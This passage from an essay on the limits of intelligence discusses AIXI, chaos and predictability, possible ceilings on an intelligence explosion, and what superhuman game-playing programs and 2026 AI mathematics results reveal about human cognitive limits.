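V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. A 10-digit program gives an environment a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-digit program gives it a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

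*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) concludes that intelligence on this measure has a maximum. The agent that reaches it, called AIXI, considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the best possible average across environments, but it can't get the best possible result in every one. Suppose two environments both begin with a choice between two identical doors, and all the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in, so any choice that does well in one does badly in the other.

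No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to deal with infinitely many programs and, due to the halting problem, could not reliably identify the ones that never finish. Real machines can only approach AIXI's score.

Hutter also uses the simpler example of chess, which, like noughts and crosses, has a perfect strategy. Playing it would mean following every possible line of play to the end and choosing a move that guarantees the best result. That search is far too long for any real computer, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play. Hutter allows that a computer made from all the matter in the universe might manage perfect chess, but probably not perfect Go.

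We cannot tell from the maximum score where humans stand, and nobody can add up a person's results in infinitely many environments, most of them unlike anything people have met. The score also depends on the programming language used to work out K, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Changing the language changes the weight given to each environment, which can change which of two agents scores higher.

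Hutter thinks people are probably far below the maximum possible intelligence, but he can't rule out that they are close to it. He notes that behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to suit people's actual goals. If people were close to the maximum, advanced machines would differ from them mainly in speed and in how much information they had. People could then record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion, as long as the recording equipment could keep up.

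### How much room there is above people

Hutter expects a large gap mainly because he extrapolates from other animals. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, and in neither case is the difference only one of speed. He sees no good reason why the series should end with us. Bostrom has added that humans built a technological civilisation because they were the first species on earth able to, not because they were ideally suited to it. The first species able to do this is probably only just intelligent enough. This is a good reason to think that people are not at the top, but it does not show how much room is left.

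The brain's limits on size, energy and speed, which Carlsmith lists, are another reason, since machines need not share them. But extra speed and memory don't help with every task. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala therefore looks at what makes human experts good at their work, and concludes that they have learned which details of a situation matter and what usually follows from them. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know was there. A machine could learn from far more fires than any lieutenant attends and track more details at once.

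Learning of this kind depends on feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and become good at their jobs. Sotala cites a survey that lists intelligence analysts, who may never find out, among the professions that perform badly. A machine that had to learn from the same poor feedback would have the same difficulty.

Sotala's best evidence of room for improvement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The project scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and anyone who always answered 50% would score 0.5. In the first year the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. Someone who always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 65% would score 0.25, and someone who always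 gave it about 57% would score 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%, though some of that improvement may reflect easier questions. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

Most people were therefore a long way from the limit of what anyone could predict. But superforecasters are human, so their success doesn't show that anything could predict better than the best humans. Their methods do suggest how a machine might do so. They broke each question into parts and investigated each part separately, which is slow for one person, but a machine could investigate many parts at once. Accuracy on political questions still falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Sotala accepts that such limits are real, but points out that people may be far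 from them.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is less sure that there is much room above human intelligence. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Every machine must obey physical laws, and complex systems can also have limits that people discover only by observation. For example, primates with bigger brains tend to live in bigger groups, from which researchers have estimated that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh thinks intelligence might have a limit of this sort. He sees no reason to suppose that such a limit is either close to human intelligence or far above it.

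Yampolskiy replied that the limits may be too far away for any machine to reach in practice. He also argued that unsolvable problems do not prevent superintelligence, because a machine can far surpass people without solving them, and there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Neither man measured the distance between humans and the limits, but the evidence favours a large one. Walsh himself grants that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains.

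Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about how improvements add up. Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 100 and its first redesign adds 50. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, as Walsh suggests, the machine never reaches 200. If the redesigns instead add 50, then 50/2, then 50/3, and so on, as in Yampolskiy's answer, its ability has no limit, but it needs about 37 million redesigns to reach 1,000. Unlimited progress can therefore be too slow to be of much use. Yampolskiy adds that a better machine might find bigger improvements, so that returns would not diminish at all.

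In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, goes further than Walsh. He argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that each must be finite because science knows of no infinite physical quantity. He then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Kelly may well be right that every ability has a limit, but a finite limit can still be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 25 million times that of the best sprinter.

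Kelly also thinks no single machine could beat people at everything, because a designer always has to trade one ability against another. This seriously constrains a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, but it matters less for a computer, which can have more memory and hold a chess program and a translation program without making either worse.

Kelly's argument about experiments is stronger. He writes that thought alone will not reveal how cells age, and that many experiments on living things take months or years. Even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Hutter similarly suspects that limited information limits what an agent can do, however fast it thinks. But Kelly overstates the point, because people can still make new discoveries from old data. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses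 largely from observations the astronomer Tycho Brahe had already made. A cleverer mind might need fewer experiments, though it would still need some.

### Tasks that no mind can do well

The room for improvement above human ability is easier to judge on a particular task than in general. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses "headroom" to mean the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. People have no headroom in noughts and crosses, because almost anyone can learn to play it perfectly. They have some in chess, where computers have beaten the best players since 1997. In pinball, according to AI Impacts, neither a person nor a superintelligence could plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back.

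Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain the last case by chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. They imagine a superintelligence that has as much computing power as it wants but is still bound by the laws of physics. Unlike Laplace's mind, any real mind has to start from measurements, which are never exact.

Suppose errors in a system grow by a factor of e, about 2.718, in every period of length T. A forecast stops being useful when the error becomes too large to tolerate, so it lasts for

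T × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Measuring a million times more precisely lengthens the forecast by T × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 periods of length T. Adding another 14 periods would require another millionfold improvement in precision. If errors grew only in proportion to time, the first millionfold improvement would make the forecast last a million times as long. AI Impacts puts T at less than a second for chaotic activity in the brain, so measuring that activity a million times more precisely would extend a prediction by less than 14 seconds.

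Some systems may be even less predictable. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz about fluids that move on many scales at once, as the atmosphere does. Lorenz proposed that a forecast of such a fluid cannot last beyond a certain time, however small the initial error is, because errors grow faster in small whirls of air than in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. Each improvement in measurement lets forecasters track smaller whirls but gains them less time than the last improvement did, and these gains, like those of Walsh's machine, add up to a fixed total. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, and a common estimate of the atmosphere's own limit is about two weeks. If that estimate is right, better methods could add some days to a daily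 forecast, but not months.

People are close to the best possible performance at noughts and crosses, because the game is so easy, and at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year, because the forecast is so hard. No mind could do much better at either, so human performance on these tasks is not evidence of a ceiling specific to human minds.

Limits on prediction also don't always limit skill. The post *You can't predict a game of pinball* claimed that chaos puts a ceiling on how well anyone can perform. A commenter fairly objected that unpredictable bounces don't show that pinball skill has a ceiling. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim before they shoot, so they rarely have to predict a long series of bounces. The post itself says that people often improve by avoiding the chaos.

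People can also control things they cannot predict. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a hand will be leaning a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by moving the hand as soon as it tips. AI Impacts says the same of chaotic systems in general, including people, which someone could steer by correcting errors faster than they grow. In some stories, an AI causes a disaster by saying something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events. AI Impacts reasonably calls such a plan ridiculous, because no mind could foresee the whole chain. But a machine that could watch what happened and keep adjusting would not need to foresee it.

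The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that the difference could arise because employers and voters also choose leaders for other qualities they need, such as charisma. A small advantage can also matter a lot if it recurs. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but an edge of less than 3% on each bet is enough to make it rich.

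### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

In August 2026 Ord warned that an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself. People who discuss such an explosion sometimes assume that it would end only at those limits, and so would produce something close to a perfect reasoner. Ord lists six possible sources of a ceiling, most of which limit only a particular kind of machine or a particular stage of its development.

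| Source of the ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and cannot predict everything | Nothing |
| Available resources | Our solar system has only one star | A mind that drew on many stars |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Another kind of computer |
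| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Another method |
| Training data | People have recorded little about skills that are hard to put into words | New data on those skills |
| The starting AI | The first system may have flaws that it passes on or cannot overcome | A different starting system |

The second ceiling could last a very long time. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but even at the speed of light a machine would need years to reach the nearest. Each time it doubled the distance it had travelled, the space within its reach would grow only about eightfold. The last ceiling is the most important for predictions, because two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. A machine might far surpass people and still be much less capable than another machine that began from a better design.

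Ord uses the logistic equation to show how growth could slow down near a ceiling:

growth in ability per unit of time = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the machine's ability, k sets how fast it grows at first, and K is the ceiling (not the program length in Legg and Hutter's formula). While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms are equal and growth stops. At 1% of the ceiling, ability grows 99% as fast as it would from the same level with no ceiling.

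Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, and ability at first doubles every year. The machine would reach half the ceiling after about 20 years. For the first 13 of those years, its growth rate would fall by less than 1%, far too little to detect with today's rough measures of intelligence. As with the flocks, early measurements would not show whether there was a ceiling.

The second term could represent a machine slowing down because it was running out of possible improvements, or because it had become so large and complex that each change caused new problems. In the latter case it would stop before reaching the best possible design.

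Ord also distinguishes a ceiling on ability from a limit on how quickly ability can grow. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This requires the rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short, which Ord thinks very unlikely. Training a better model takes months, and developing new machinery for making chips can take decades. Faster machines could shorten these rounds, but probably not without limit.

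Ord thinks progress would plausibly speed up as machines replaced human researchers, continue at a steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. An explosion could therefore be too fast for people to manage even if its ceiling were fairly low. His example is AI research that simply runs ten times as fast, so each year brings a decade of progress.

### The same limit on two scales

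How close something seems to its ceiling can depend on how people measure it. Ord compares a system's reliability, the share of tasks it gets right, with the average time between its failures. The table below uses the average number of tasks between failures instead of time. It also shows how often the system would complete a 100-step job if any mistake ruined it.

| Reliability | Average tasks per failure | Chance of completing 100 steps |
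|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99% |

Reliability can never pass 100%, so the gains in the first column shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then to 0.09. The number of tasks per failure, which measures the same progress, rises tenfold each time and has no upper limit. Someone who needs single answers will hardly notice the change from 99% to 99.9%, but for a job of 100 steps, it turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

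Hutter gives a similar example using chess. If perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence is I, he can replace I with 1/(1 − I), which grows without limit as the program approaches perfection. He thinks the original scale is more natural, because a program that rises from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better. But he points out that a fraction of a second can decide a race, and that among nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might determine which one survives.

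Some changes of scale cannot hide a ceiling. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. As Walsh also noted, people can disagree about whether progress is exponential just because they use different scales. But if the odds could rise without limit, so could the rating, because it depends on the logarithm of the odds, and logarithms have no upper limit. Hutter's 1/(1 − I), by contrast, converts a scale with a maximum into one without.

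Even that change keeps the players in the same order. A perfect chess player has no finite score on the new scale, but still nobody can play better. If people agree on how to rank minds, the choice of units does not affect whether a best possible mind exists, only the size of the gap between it and a human. The claim that a machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as a person therefore means little until someone specifies what the number measures.

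A score can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that never failed at one kind of office work would have an infinite time between failures, but it might still be unable to invent a new theory or learn a new skill from a few examples. Ord applies this warning to a measure from the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of the tasks that an AI can complete half the time. If that length became infinite, it would show that the AI had mastered the kind of tasks METR tests, not that it could do everything a person can.

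## What machines that outperform people show about human limits, from 2016

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have, and some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. People had played Go for more than two thousand years, so the match showed that long practice had left them well short of perfect play. It did not show whether people had missed such moves because they depend on ideas people cannot grasp, or just because nobody had found them yet. Players have since had years to study the programs that beat them, and what they have learned is some evidence about which explanation is right.

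### Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program stronger than any human to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen instead. If the player's move left a 49% chance of winning and the program's would have left 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The researchers generated 58 billion alternative game patterns to make these comparisons, or about 10,000 for each move.

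Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professional Go play had stayed roughly level for decades, then improved significantly after programs overtook people. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and new moves became associated with better decisions.

According to Scientific American, the researchers found that memorising sequences from the programs would not fully explain the players' improvement and was unlikely to explain their new moves. But every professional could study the programs, so the researchers had no comparison group, and something else that changed in those years may have helped. A program also did the grading, so players who picked up its habits would score well even where the habits were bad, though this is a small worry while programs are so much stronger than people.

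The later improvement shows that professionals had not reached the limit of human ability in 2015. Their level scores might have suggested that they had, much as researchers once gave up on the maize line whose protein had stopped rising. Professionals still lose to the best programs, so their improvement doesn't show how much better they can get.

People can also use discoveries that they would probably not have made themselves. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. He had learned to exploit a weakness that another program found by playing more than a million games against the leading one.

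### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better place to look for ideas foreign to people, because it learned by playing against itself and never studied human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for patterns of activity linked to particular plans. They kept patterns that were unusual in human play and that a second network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these patterns and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions of the same sort. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people did not have, but that people can learn it.

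The study had only four players and no control group practising on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The researchers also discarded any pattern that the second network could not learn. Their result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but the ideas a grandmaster would be least able to learn may be among those discarded.

AlphaZero could beat everyone at chess even if people could learn every idea behind its play. It played about 44 million games against itself in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. During a game it examined about 80,000 positions a second, and a person examining one position a second would need 22 hours to match one second of its search. Someone who lost every game to it might still understand each of its plans after a good explanation.

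Some winning chess moves may have no short explanation. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the best play in every position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate, and strong players can see no purpose in most of the early ones. A more intelligent mind might find a plan in those moves, or they might be right only because of an enormous number of separate variations.

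### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test than games because its subject matter is far wider. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had by then corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even if 42% of the original tier had been unanswerable, a perfect solver could have scored 58%, so the corrections explain only part of the rise.

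The FrontierMath problems can't reveal a human ceiling, because people wrote them and know the answers. Problems that nobody has solved are more informative. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that an unreleased model had produced a large set of results on such problems. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, and claimed a full solution for 63% of these results and a solution of special cases for another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result worth publishing on about 9% of them.

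The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is most concerned about the more than half of the results that no computer has checked.

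### Checking a proof and understanding it

OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, for about 42% of the results. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it catches mistakes such as a wrong sign. But it checks only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's whole numbers, because they include no negatives. A formula with a minus sign can therefore mean something different in Lean than on paper, and a valid proof of it may not prove the intended result. A person has to compare the two statements, and nobody had confirmed that they matched when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

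In September OpenAI released its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If there are two proofs, someone could study the written one for years and still not know why the Lean one works.

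Later in the autumn, five physicists accepted a proof that they said they did not fully understand. OpenAI had announced on 26 October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company asked the five to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The Lean code runs to about a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages. A specialist who could master five pages a day would need almost eight months to read it, so the fact that the physicists did not fully understand it after two weeks is weak evidence about what people can grasp.

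In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all had the same colour. They used a computer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Anyone can understand the question and check a small piece of the proof, but nobody knows why the colouring fails at 7,825. There may be no reason except that every possible colouring fails, in which case a superintelligence would not understand it any better than people do.

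### How much mathematicians have followed

Mathematicians have struggled with some of the new proofs. One of OpenAI's October results settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result had simplified his work by removing technical difficulties, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same summary cites a newspaper report that researchers had verified the proof, but does not identify them or explain how they checked it.

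Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which can stop readers from following a proof they would understand if it were written well. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts rubbish, according to Infobae. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

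Human proofs can take years to understand too. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until 2006 to write out the details. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki published more than 500 pages on the abc conjecture. Most experts who tried could not follow them, and two leading ones later identified a step they believed to be wrong. When experts cannot follow an argument, the argument itself may be flawed. Checking a proof in Lean removes most of that doubt, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

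There are also signs that people can follow much of what these machines produce. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Scientific American reports that experts who read it closely found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent human work without proper credit. They could hardly have recognised those ideas without understanding an important part of the proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that OpenAI's earlier disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already led to further work in both fields.

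The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, people lacked time and specialists rather than a necessary concept. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London similarly regards the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created.

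These results are a weak test of whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. Models that learn from human mathematics are likely to use human concepts, and people may be able to understand a proof made of familiar concepts even if it is exhausting to follow. AlphaZero was a stronger test in that respect because it learned without human games, but only within chess.

### Puzzles that people can solve

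Machines that solve problems beyond the best mathematicians can still do badly on puzzles that ordinary people manage. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, whose rules and aim the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, the best result so far on the set-up it uses to compare different companies' models. This uneven record fits de Waal's view that minds need not form a single hierarchy.

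But Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. When ARC Prize let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long records, it scored 99.9%. The gain was even larger at medium effort, from 38.6% to 98.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

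Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that other developers cannot use the more favourable set-up, and that the puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. The 99.9% score is therefore not a fair basis for ranking companies or proof of general intelligence, but it does show that the lower score was not Astra's ceiling. Someone who judged Astra by the standard test alone would have mistaken a shortage of memory for an inability to solve the puzzles, and could just as easily misjudge people who work without notes or good teaching.

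### What would be evidence of a ceiling

Even if nobody could follow a machine's well-tested theory, there would be several possible explanations:

| Why people cannot follow the result | What would help them |
|---|---|
| The account is badly written | A clearer account |
| They lack the background | More study |
| It is too long for one person | More time, a shorter version, or sharing the work |
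| It has no explanation beyond a mass of cases | Nothing, and other machines could not understand it either |
| The idea is closed to human minds | Nothing, although another machine could learn it |

Only the last would be the cognitive closure that McGinn describes, and it is the only one that Deutsch's claim about universal explainers rules out. To distinguish it from a mass of cases, researchers could try to teach the idea to a second machine, as Schut and colleagues did. If that machine learned it from a few examples and could then solve new problems, there would be something to understand. If the best teachers then failed to teach it to people, however long they tried and whatever notation they invented, a human ceiling would be the most likely explanation.

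Early failure should change few minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular theory is closed to people. If it is closed, people will certainly fail to understand it in the first two months. But a very hard theory that is open to them might also defeat them for that long, with a probability of perhaps 90%. After two months of failure, the chance that the theory is closed is

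0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

or 11%, hardly more than before. Now suppose people fail for thirty years with the best possible teaching, and that an open theory would have had only a 5% chance of defeating them for so long. The 0.9 at the end of the formula becomes 0.05, and the chance of closure rises to 69%. The figures are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones. But no length of failure would bring the answer to 100%, because the next teacher might succeed. None of OpenAI's autumn results had been public for even three months by the end of November 2026.

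Apparent success also needs testing, because people could mistake a machine's satisfying but simplified account for the real theory. The grandmasters had to find moves in positions they had not studied, and students of a machine's theory should likewise have to apply it to new cases without the machine's help. If they could, that theory would be within human reach, though a harder one might not be.
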